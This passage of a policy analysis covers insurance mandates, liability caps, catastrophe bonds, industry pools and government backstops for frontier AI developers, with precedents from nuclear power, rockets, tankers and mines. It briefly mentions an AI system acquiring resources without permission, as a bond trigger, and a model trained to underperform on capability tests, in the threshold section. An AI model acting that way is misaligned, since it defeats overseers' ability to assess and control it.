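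Weil would amend the bill to require insurance and have insurers do the assessments. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess developers or hire evaluators to do it, and would write safety conditions into their policies. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Weil bases the proposal on Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with fire insurers' backing. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the buyers are usually the people at risk and want safe products, but frontier AI mostly endangers people who aren't its customers.

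An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to judge the risk of a $10 billion accident correctly, because it would have to pay for one. But insurers also compete for customers, and many cyber insurers kept their questionnaires because clients disliked closer inspection. Weil concedes that an insurer would have little more at stake than an auditor in a $2 trillion disaster. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. It would be simpler for the regulator to assign auditors and bill the developers, which would stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, though the auditors still wouldn't lose money by being wrong.

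### What insurers sell now

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an allegation alone. Some insurers want the exclusions mainly as an option, and AIG says it has no plans to use the one it requested.

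These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the developers. Developers' standard contracts also limit what they owe those businesses, in OpenAI's case to a year's fees. A small company could therefore find that neither its insurer nor its supplier will pay. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

One reason for the retreat is that a single defect could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If they all use the same model and a defect in it causes each of them that loss, the insurer owes $10 billion. Insurers also can't easily see how customers use AI. Partly because of these problems, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank,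 found that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive with $10 billion that the parent could not withdraw would protect victims much as a bond does. But it brings in no outside money, and it is unlikely to refuse cover to its own parent. For this reason Trout would not let a developer satisfy an insurance mandate with a captive that covers only that developer.

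### Capped liability and a mutual insurer

Insurers are more willing to cover a loss that has a limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a special rule for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only party victims could sue. Making the developer solely liable would reduce litigation and spare insurers from paying several defendants' claims over the same event.

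A liability cap is less generous to developers than it sounds, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. If the cap is well above what a developer could pay by itself and insurance covers the difference, victims receive more than they would without either. Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought it would only make them do less.

The growth of the largest developers has weakened this argument. In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution would halve a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. Under unlimited strict liability, a developer worth $1.5 trillion would save $5 billion a year in expected damages by taking the precaution. If liability were capped at $200 billion, it would save only $1 billion and might skip it. A cap for such a developer would have to be far higher, and insurers could not cover that amount.

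Trout hopes that developers will form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay according to its own risk and would lose money if another member were careless, but none would control the board. If developers refused, the government could require them to buy insurance and make insurers offer it through a joint company. American nuclear operators use both arrangements. Five developers contributing $10 billion each would give a mutual $50 billion, which is far more than any single insurer offers them now but only 2.5 percent of a $2 trillion loss.

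### Catastrophe bonds for AI

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI developers, like those insurers already sell to hedge funds and other investors to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company would hold the investors' money, and developers would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurred, the company would release the money to fund payouts.

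The trigger, which defines the disaster, is hard to write. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. A third trigger, total AI losses across the industry, avoids arguments about which company was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it.

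They estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want an extra four to six times that for taking the risk. The yearly return would therefore be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the fund could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover half the losses from a $10 billion accident. A $500 million fund would cover 0.05% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster.

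Developers with worse scores on an independent risk index would pay a higher return, to encourage safety. The effect would be small at first, since a developer responsible for $100 million of the fund would pay only $4 million more a year at 14 percent than at 10 percent. The index would also depend on the same safety assessments that insurers find difficult.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also refuse to buy because they distrusted the trigger, or did not want a bond that would lose its value just when their technology shares were falling.

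### A pool of rivals

An industry pool would draw on the developers' own wealth, which far exceeds what insurers or bond investors are offering. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, models the pool on state associations in which insurers pay the claims that a failed insurer leaves unpaid. Each developer's share of the unpaid damages would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

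Suppose a developer causes $500 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. If three rivals had to cover the remaining $400 billion in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, they would owe $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. If the smallest rival is worth only $50 billion, it fails too, and at least $30 billion remains unpaid unless the rules pass that shortfall to the other two.

The pool would not directly make the first developer more careful, since it loses $100 billion either way, so the pressure would have to come from its rivals. If the yearly chance of this disaster were 1 percent, halving that chance would save the rival with the 50 percent share $1 billion a year on average. That rival might share its safety methods, or press for a mutual that inspects every member. Friedman expects this to weaken the race to release models first, because a careless competitor would become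 expensive for everyone.

Rivals would have trouble inspecting one another without revealing trade secrets, though, and antitrust law might stand in the way of agreements to slow down. Each would also be tempted to leave the monitoring to the others. If the formula bases shares on computing power and revenue, a developer that spends heavily on safety pays as much as a careless one of the same size, a problem familiar from cyber insurance. Friedman suggests that the pool could begin paying only when commercial insurance ran out.

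### The government as last insurer

The federal government already shares insurers' losses from terrorism, under a program that limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Weil thinks a similar program could cover AI losses too large for private insurers, with a payout limit that matches the size of the risk. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a program and introduce it in stages.

A free government backstop would help victims by shifting the losses they now bear to the public, but it would not improve safety. In the coverage example, the developer would still have no reason to take the second precaution if the government promised to pay everything above $10 billion.

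Trout would make developers pay the government for the promise, through a fee on every training run above a certain size, based on the expected harm. In the example, a 0.1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $2 billion. Halving the chance would save the developer $1 billion, so the $30 million precaution would be well worth taking. Because the government collects the fee beforehand, the fee encourages precaution even against disasters that would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

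The government would get its probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would give an estimate and also predict the others' answers. Experts whose answers were more common than predicted would be paid more. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly would earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests surveying far more independent experts than developers, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

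But honest experts can all be wrong, and a mistaken estimate would distort the fee just as it would distort a jury's award. Trout's sample survey question also covers only computing power. Unless the survey covered each developer's safeguards too, developers would reduce their fees mainly by training smaller models.

Trout proposes spending some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and the others give nothing, the government adds nothing. This rewards research that several developers expect to use, which each would otherwise leave its rivals to fund.

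### When nobody will sell the cover

A requirement to carry insurance that no insurer will sell can amount to a ban. CSIS observes that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. For example, the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required this cover for loans, and Trout writes that major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

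Weil isn't troubled if a high premium forces a developer to slow down or change direction, since the system is meant to work that way. This is reasonable when the premium reflects the expected harm and the developer captures most of the model's benefits. A refusal to insure is harder to interpret, because insurers may refuse when a model is too dangerous but also when they lack data or capital. Suppose a model produces $40 billion of benefits a year and $1 billion of expected harm, but insurers will sell its developer only $300 million of cover. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and accepts no substitute for insurance, the developer must withdraw the model, and society loses a net $39 billion a year.

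Whether the requirement is a ban therefore depends on what else the law accepts. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could post a $10 billion bond, but a developer worth $2 billion could not, and might have to stop or sell itself to a larger company. Small developers are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so the rule would restrict the companies it is most meant for. But it would also leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

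A legislature could begin with a minimum level of cover that insurers already offer and raise it as the market grew. It could also let a regulator waive the requirement when nobody would sell cover. But a developer might then qualify for a waiver by telling insurers so little that they all refused, so the developer should first have to open its models to the regulator's inspectors. If legislators want to stop frontier development until someone proves it safe, they could do so openly with a licensing law. An insurance requirement that nobody can meet would leave the decision to insurers, who answer to their owners and have no duty to weigh the model's benefits to the public.

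## What other industries had to guarantee, and on what evidence

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, but insurers would not fully cover the risk. By 1956 several companies were refusing to run a reactor without protection from the claims a large accident might bring. Many of the AI proposals are modeled on the resulting law and on later laws for rockets, oil tankers and mines. When lawmakers passed these laws, they had seen much more harm from some of the industries than from others.

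### Nuclear power

*Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter of *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), recounts the negotiations behind the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers had formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover per reactor. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, but the nuclear companies wanted more than the pools offered. The head of New York's electric utility said it would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois.

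The Act required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as insurers would sell, which was $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and nobody owed anything above the $560 million total. Neither the $60 million nor the $500 million came from a study of what an accident would cost. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, and Senator Clinton Anderson thought a fixed sum would reassure colleagues who worried about the budget. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, had asked that there be no limit, because it saw no sound basis for any particular number.

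Congress had some evidence of danger, although no commercial reactor had hurt a member of the public. Reactor cores had partly melted in Ontario in 1952 and in Idaho in 1955 without killing anyone. The most important document was WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study that reached the commission in March 1957. Its worst case was a reactor about 30 miles from a large city releasing half its radioactive material into the air. In the worst weather considered, this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

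The study's probability estimates were much weaker. Some experts refused to give any. Others put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor, and the study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". If the highest estimate was right, 100 reactors would average one such accident every thousand years. At 3,000 deaths per accident, that is three deaths a year, or about a one in 50 million yearly chance of death for each American. At $7 billion of damage per accident, the expected yearly loss per reactor would be $70,000 using the highest estimate and $7 using the lowest. Legislators considering AI also have a fairly detailed description of a disaster but no reliable estimate of its probability.

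Representative Chet Holifield of California instead thought the insurers' refusal to provide full cover was a good reason to build reactors only on isolated government land. Few colleagues listened, and the House passed the bill by voice vote after struggling to keep a quorum.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise to pay with the industry's own money. If damage from an accident exceeded the private insurance, every operator would pay up to $5 million per large reactor. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), this ended most of the federal commitment when the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982. The operators' payments could then reach $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance covered the original $560 million.

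The amounts are now much larger. Each site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance since January 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the later payments at up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion. With the private insurance and a possible 5 percent surcharge on the later payments, the total is more than $16 billion. The private insurance is cheap, at an average of $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.

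The private insurance alone covered the liability claims from the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In all, the insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Cleaning up the plant cost another $973 million, which liability insurance did not cover. The NRC has since required separate insurance for cleanup.

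A larger accident would exhaust the fund. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, and a $16 billion fund would cover about 8 percent of that. In 1957, the original $560 million would have covered the same share of the $7 billion worst case.

People living near two planned plants challenged the liability cap in court, and a federal judge agreed that it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978, nine months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Chief Justice Burger acknowledged that any ceiling based on such uncertain quantities would be arbitrary, but found that Congress could reasonably choose one to encourage the industry. He thought strict licensing and the threat of its own losses would keep the utility careful.

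Operators have since become more willing to police one another. Trout describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants, went to a utility's board and the NRC after the utility ignored its warnings, which led to the firing of two top executives. Supporters of shared liability for AI developers hope for this kind of pressure. But operators founded the institute only after Three Mile Island, when they had already shared liability for several years, so the accident and the fear of tougher regulation probably mattered more than shared liability did.

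### Commercial space launch

Congress wrote the financial rules for private rockets in 1988, before the first licensed launch in 1989. A launch company must show that it could pay for the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) gives the ceilings on this requirement as $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. The requirement can be lower if insurance is not available at a reasonable price. The government may pay further claims by the public, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars.

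The word "probable" is misleading, because the FAA counts losses to the public that have as little as a one in ten million chance of happening. Suppose the worst accident at least that likely would kill or injure 30 people. The company would need $90 million of insurance if the FAA values each casualty at $3 million, or $180 million if it uses $6 million, plus an amount for property damage. A less likely accident that would kill hundreds does not affect the requirement, though the government might have to help pay for it.

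The calculation goes out of date. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), an audit for Congress, found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988, with a $3 million casualty figure based on 2002 data. A research institute later recommended $5 million to $6 million, and by 2016 the FAA had adopted newer risk models. But in 2021 it still had not finished reviewing its probability thresholds, according to a later GAO update.

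Congress had good evidence about rockets even without a commercial accident. The government had been launching them for three decades and knew how often they failed and where the debris fell. Congress also had a legal reason to act, because the United States had agreed by treaty to compensate other countries for damage from launches from its territory. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor had scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union had paid C$3 million.

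The system is largely untested. In 2012 the FAA required an average of $99 million of insurance, and no public claim had ever exceeded a launch company's cover. The record shows that the required insurance was affordable, at about 1 percent of the amount covered, but it can't show whether the government's promise would work after a catastrophe, when Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

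### Oil tankers

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 within 17 months of a disaster that millions of people had watched on television. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil killed huge numbers of seabirds and ruined fisheries, though the grounding itself killed no people. Congress had been arguing over a comprehensive oil spill law for about 15 years.

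The Act made owners of large tankers strictly liable for cleanup and damages up to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume) or $10 million, whichever was greater. Owners had to prove in advance that they could pay this amount. Earlier federal law had limited cleanup liability to $150 per ton. The *Exxon Valdez* measured about 95,000 gross tons, so the new limit would have been about $114 million. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup alone. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or if its violation of a safety rule contributed to the spill, but even then the owner only has to guarantee the limited amount. Since 2023, the limit for a large double-hulled tanker has been $2,500 per ton, or about $238 million for a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*.

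A fund financed by a tax of 5 cents a barrel would cover some of the remaining costs, originally up to $1 billion per spill. In 2004, the tanker *Athos I* hit an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled about 264,000 gallons of oil. The cleanup cost $133 million. The owner's liability was capped at about $45 million, and the fund reimbursed the owner for the other $88 million.

The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to provide the guarantees, because the Act would let claimants sue them directly. Shipowners warned that oil imports could stop when the guarantee rule began to apply to tankers in December 1994. New specialist companies agreed to sell the guarantees in time, and imports continued. This is a useful precedent for legislators who face similar warnings about AI. However, the dispute was over the terms of ordinary pollution insurance that tankers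 already had, while frontier developers would be asking for cover that hardly exists.

The Act's largest test came in 2010, when an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a spill that has cost BP more than $65 billion. The Act capped liability for damages other than cleanup at $75 million, and the most that an offshore operator had to prove it could pay was $150 million. BP waived the cap, and the victims depended mainly on its wealth rather than the guarantee. A small operator could not have paid nearly as much.

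Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Liability probably helped, but the Act also required double hulls, so the figures don't show how much of the decline the financial rules caused.

### Coal mines

Before 1977, many coal companies strip-mined land and abandoned it, leaving exposed cliffs, acid water and unstable waste across much of Appalachia. In 1972 a coal company's waste dam in West Virginia collapsed and killed 125 people. President Ford vetoed two bills to regulate surface mining before President Carter signed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in August 1977.

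The Act requires a company to post a bond before it digs. The bond must be at least $10,000 and large enough for the state to hire someone else to restore the land if the company does not. The state can release up to 60 percent once the company has filled and regraded the site, and must keep some of the rest until plants have grown back for five years, or ten in dry regions. By 2017 coal companies had provided guarantees of about $10 billion. Supporters of assurance bonds for AI want a similar system, but it would be harder to judge when to release an AI developer's bond, because a mine inspector can see whether plants have grown back.

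The worst failures came from an exception that let financially strong companies guarantee their own work with a "self-bond", a promise to pay with no money set aside. When coal prices fell, three of the largest producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Alpha owed Wyoming $411 million in self-bonds, and the state settled for a priority claim to $61 million during the bankruptcy. The public avoided most of the potential loss because the mines kept operating and other guarantees replaced the self-bonds.

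Outside guarantors can fail too. In 2020 West Virginia asked a court to appoint someone to manage more than 100 mining permits held by a failing company. State officials warned that if they claimed on all the company's bonds at once, the surety might fail and the state's cleanup fund might run out. One surety may have backed many mines that all lose money when coal prices fall, so it could face many claims at once.

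Minimum capital rules for AI developers have the same weakness as the self-bonds, because a developer could pass the test while it was rich and be unable to pay later.

### Hardrock mines

Gold, copper and other hardrock mines have also left a great deal of pollution. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, and the cleanup cost taxpayers more than $150 million. Under Section 108(b) of the 1980 Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of toxic sites, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require financial security "consistent with the degree and duration of risk" from hazardous substances. The EPA did almost nothing to carry out this requirement for decades, until environmental groups sued.

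In January 2017, the Obama administration's EPA proposed a rule that would have required 221 mines and processing sites to guarantee about $7.1 billion in total. The Trump administration dropped it that December. The EPA reasoned that modern mines were much safer than the old ones and already had to post reclamation bonds under other state and federal programs. It also estimated that the rule would cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year and save the government only about $15 million.

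Environmental groups challenged the decision, arguing that the EPA should have considered risks to health and the environment. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision on July 19, 2019, accepting the agency's narrower reading of "risk" as the chance that taxpayers would have to pay for a cleanup.

The EPA's decision not to require another financial guarantee from hardrock mines is probably the best precedent for opponents of AI bonds. The industry had a long record of expensive damage, but the EPA decided that the remaining risk did not justify the requirement. However, it relied heavily on safety rules and bonds that mines already had. A legislature could use the same reasoning for AI only if other rules had already reduced the risk and secured some money for victims.

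### Which rules came before the harm

| Industry | Required guarantee | Original amount | More recent amount | Harm before the decision | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (1957) | Insurance, and later payments by all operators | $560 million, mostly federal money | More than $16 billion | Two partial meltdowns, no deaths | Insurers paid $71 million after Three Mile Island |
| Space launch (1988) | Insurance for the maximum probable loss | At most $500 million for public claims | Same ceiling; average of $99 million in 2012 | No licensed launches yet | By 2012, no claim above a company's insurance |
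| Oil tankers (1990) | Proof of ability to pay up to the liability limit | $1,200 per gross ton | $2,500 per gross ton with a double hull | *Exxon Valdez* spill | Fund paid $88 million of the *Athos I* cleanup |
| Coal mines (1977) | Bond for restoring the land | Full estimated cost | About $10 billion nationally in 2017 | Widespread damage to land and water | Self-bonds proved weak in bankruptcies |
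| Hardrock mines (rejected in 2017) | No new guarantee | $7.1 billion proposed | None | Many polluted, abandoned mines | None |

Congress made the nuclear and launch rules before either commercial industry had killed a member of the public, so the evidence came from engineering calculations and the behavior of companies and insurers. General Electric's Francis McCune told Congress in 1954 that a nuclear accident could "exceed the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company", according to Mazuzan and Walker. Anthropic, which also has a financial interest in its technology, made a similar admission when it warned investors about the limits of insurance.

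But the nuclear and launch industries also got benefits they wanted. Price-Anderson capped nuclear operators' liability, and the 1988 law gave launch companies a federal promise to pay. The oil and coal laws gave companies no comparable benefit, and Congress passed them only after years of visible damage. The hardrock rule would have been mostly a cost to companies, and it failed despite the industry's record.

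The nuclear precedent shows that Congress can act on a theoretical danger, but not that it will readily impose large costs on an unwilling industry on that basis. A capped scheme like Trout's resembles the nuclear bargain. Uncapped strict liability or a large cash bond would be closer to the oil and coal laws, and legislators would probably want more evidence of harm before adopting either.

### Guarantees that were also subsidies

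The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that critics of the Price-Anderson Act see its liability cap as an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might not provide as quickly.

The size of the original subsidy depended on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knew. The government charged operators $30 a year per thermal megawatt, so a reactor with 800 thermal megawatts paid $24,000 a year for up to $500 million of government coverage. If the annual chance of an accident that used all of this coverage was one in 100,000, the government's expected cost was $5,000 a year, and the operator overpaid. If the chance was one in 10,000, the expected cost was $50,000, and taxpayers covered more than half of it. The liability cap also benefited operators,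 because victims would bear any loss above it unless Congress chose to help.

Launch companies pay nothing for the federal government's promise to cover claims above their insurance. GAO noted that China, France and Russia offered their launch companies unlimited protection, and American companies said that losing the federal promise would make them less competitive. Congress originally meant the promise to be temporary but has repeatedly extended it. The latest extension, in the annual defense bill, would run through September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

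The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 places its requirement on insurers, rather than on companies whose activities might hurt people. Congress passed it to end the shortage of terrorism cover that followed the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer the cover to businesses, which are usually free to decline it. If losses from a certified attack are large enough, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to the program's yearly cap. Insurers pay nothing for this protection beforehand, but the government must recover some of its spending through later charges on policyholders.

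The program restored the market, but more than two decades later it had never paid a claim. It is a reasonable model for keeping insurance available to businesses that use AI, but like any free backstop, it would do little to make frontier developers careful.

### Where AI differs

Trout considers the risks of advanced AI about as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power in its early years. He expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, as nuclear insurers do, because rare disasters produce too few claims for ordinary statistics. This would be harder with AI. WASH-740 could offer only guesses about how often a reactor would fail, but it could calculate where the wind would carry the reactor's known contents. Rocket engineers can likewise estimate where debris will fall. There is no agreed model of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, or of how much a given safeguard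 would reduce the chance of one. An insurer could still price some familiar accidents, but its estimate for a catastrophe would rest mainly on opinion.

AI also changes too quickly for regulators who update their figures every decade or two. A reactor can run for 60 years with the same basic design, while frontier developers release new models several times a year, and each may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The FAA needed decades to replace its method for rockets. An AI regulator using a fixed formula could easily end up requiring cover for models that nobody uses anymore. Weil's proposal for a new assessment after each frontier training run would avoid this problem but require many more experts.

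The other industries' losses also have physical limits. A tanker can spill only its cargo, and a reactor can release only the radioactive material it contains. The harm can still be enormous, as Fukushima showed, but engineers can estimate an upper bound. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, and a stolen model can spread to computers its developer does not control. If someone used the model to create a contagious disease, the damage would depend on how far the disease spread.

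A legislature could still choose an arbitrary figure, as Congress did in 1957. The argument for such a guarantee would be that it pays the victims of accidents closer in scale to Three Mile Island than to Fukushima. Legislators would need another way to make developers prevent larger accidents.

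## Whether it is fair to single out frontier developers

Special financial rules for one industry are nothing new. Reactor operators, tanker owners and coal companies all have financial duties that most businesses don't. A frontier developer can still ask what it has in common with them, since the law should treat like cases alike and different cases differently. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this principle is empty until someone decides which differences matter. The color of a company's logo, for example, has no bearing on whether it should carry insurance.

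Under the Constitution, courts generally uphold an economic rule that burdens one business and spares another if the legislature could have had a rational reason for the distinction. In 1955 the Supreme Court let Oklahoma restrict opticians while exempting sellers of ready-made glasses, because a legislature may address a problem one step at a time. A frontier developer would probably lose a similar challenge to an insurance requirement, so whether the requirement is fair is mainly a question for legislators.

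### How frontier developers differ

A model that helped start an epidemic could hurt far more people than an ordinary defective product, such as a ladder. Other activities could also cause harm on this scale, and the law treats them inconsistently. Nuclear reactor operators must carry insurance, but federal law doesn't require it of university laboratories that study dangerous viruses, even though an epidemic could start there too. A developer can fairly complain that the law would be more lenient toward the laboratories, but that complaint supports requiring the laboratories to carry insurance as much as it supports exempting the developer.

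Many of the possible victims are strangers who never agreed to the risk. George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people should pay for harm from risks much greater than those their victims impose on them. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so they owe one another only reasonable care. A farmer who has never used a chatbot poses no comparable danger to an AI company, but could lose electricity in an AI-run attack on the grid. She may benefit from a drug that AI helped discover, but people who kept their power would benefit too, so the drug doesn't make up for her loss. Freight companies also endanger strangers, and they face stricter requirements than frontier developers do. Federal rules require large for-hire trucks that cross state lines to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance, or $5 million for some dangerous cargoes.

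Developers also know more about the danger than anyone else. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told an Illinois Senate hearing in April 2026 that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). The companies learned this from their own safety tests, which outsiders would have trouble repeating. But drug makers also know their products better than patients do, and the obvious remedy when companies know more than the public is disclosure rather than a bond.

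The developer's control over a model's design is a better reason to make the developer pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on how its developers safeguard it and test those safeguards. A customer can't retrain the model but does decide whether to connect it to a power station, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards.

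None of these features is unique to frontier AI, but few industries have all four. They also justify different measures. Private knowledge supports reporting and audits, while the danger to strangers and the developer's control support stricter liability. To justify requiring financial security, a legislature would also need to show that the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

### Drawing the line

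The relevant features belong to particular models, but a law needs a threshold that a company can check. California, New York and Illinois all count a general-purpose model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer can calculate the number of operations before it starts training. The three states then reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, which in California means more than $500 million a year.

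Research spending is another possible measure. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, for instance $1 billion a year. A legislature could also ignore size and cover any model that can do certain dangerous things in tests.

Consider three companies:

- A firm of 20 people has $5 million in revenue and spends $30 million a year on research. With an efficient method, it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations that can break into well-defended networks.
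- A retailer with $60 billion in revenue spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Thorough testing finds nothing dangerous.
- A company with $20 million in revenue downloads the weights of another developer's frontier model and spends $200,000 on fine-tuning, or further training, that removes its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

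| Line | Small firm, dangerous model | Retailer, harmless model | Company that fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations of the company's own training | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| More than $1 billion in research spending | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Dangerous ability shown in tests | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

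The three measures of size get every case wrong, and combining them wouldn't help. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, saying that small, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Lawfare has warned more generally that legal definitions of AI may not fit future models.

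A capability threshold would identify the right developers but is much harder to apply. It requires testing the model, agreeing on what counts as dangerous, and making sure that the developer hasn't trained the model to do badly on the test. The developer also learns the result only after training, when the model may already have caused harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure but thought it usually worked best combined with other measures.

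A sensible combination would use size to decide who must test and the test results to decide who must provide financial security. The retailer would then pay only for tests. A regulator would also need the power to order tests when it had reason to suspect a dangerous model, so that the rule could reach the small firm. The ARCH Act instead applies only to developers with both large past training runs and a dangerous capability, so it would spare the retailer but miss the small firm.

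The company that fine-tuned the model removed the safeguards, so it should answer for the results. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would make a company that deploys an AI product liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" to the product. That seems fair, but a company with $20 million in revenue could pay very little. The original developer chose to publish weights that someone could modify for $200,000, so there is a case for making it share the liability if it could have foreseen the modification.

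Revenue is an especially poor threshold for requiring financial security, because it exempts the companies least able to pay for a disaster. Exempting small firms makes more sense for reporting requirements, since long reports cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. A single revenue threshold also creates a sudden jump in costs. In the earlier example, $10 billion of cover cost $110 million a year. If a law required that cover only above $500 million in revenue, a developer that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to start spending 22 percent of its revenue on insurance. If the requirement instead rose with the estimated danger of the model, companies just above and just below $500 million would face similar costs for similarly dangerous models.

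### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois already single out frontier developers, mainly to get information from them. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which California defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The table uses a comparison the Future of Privacy Forum published before Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

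| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
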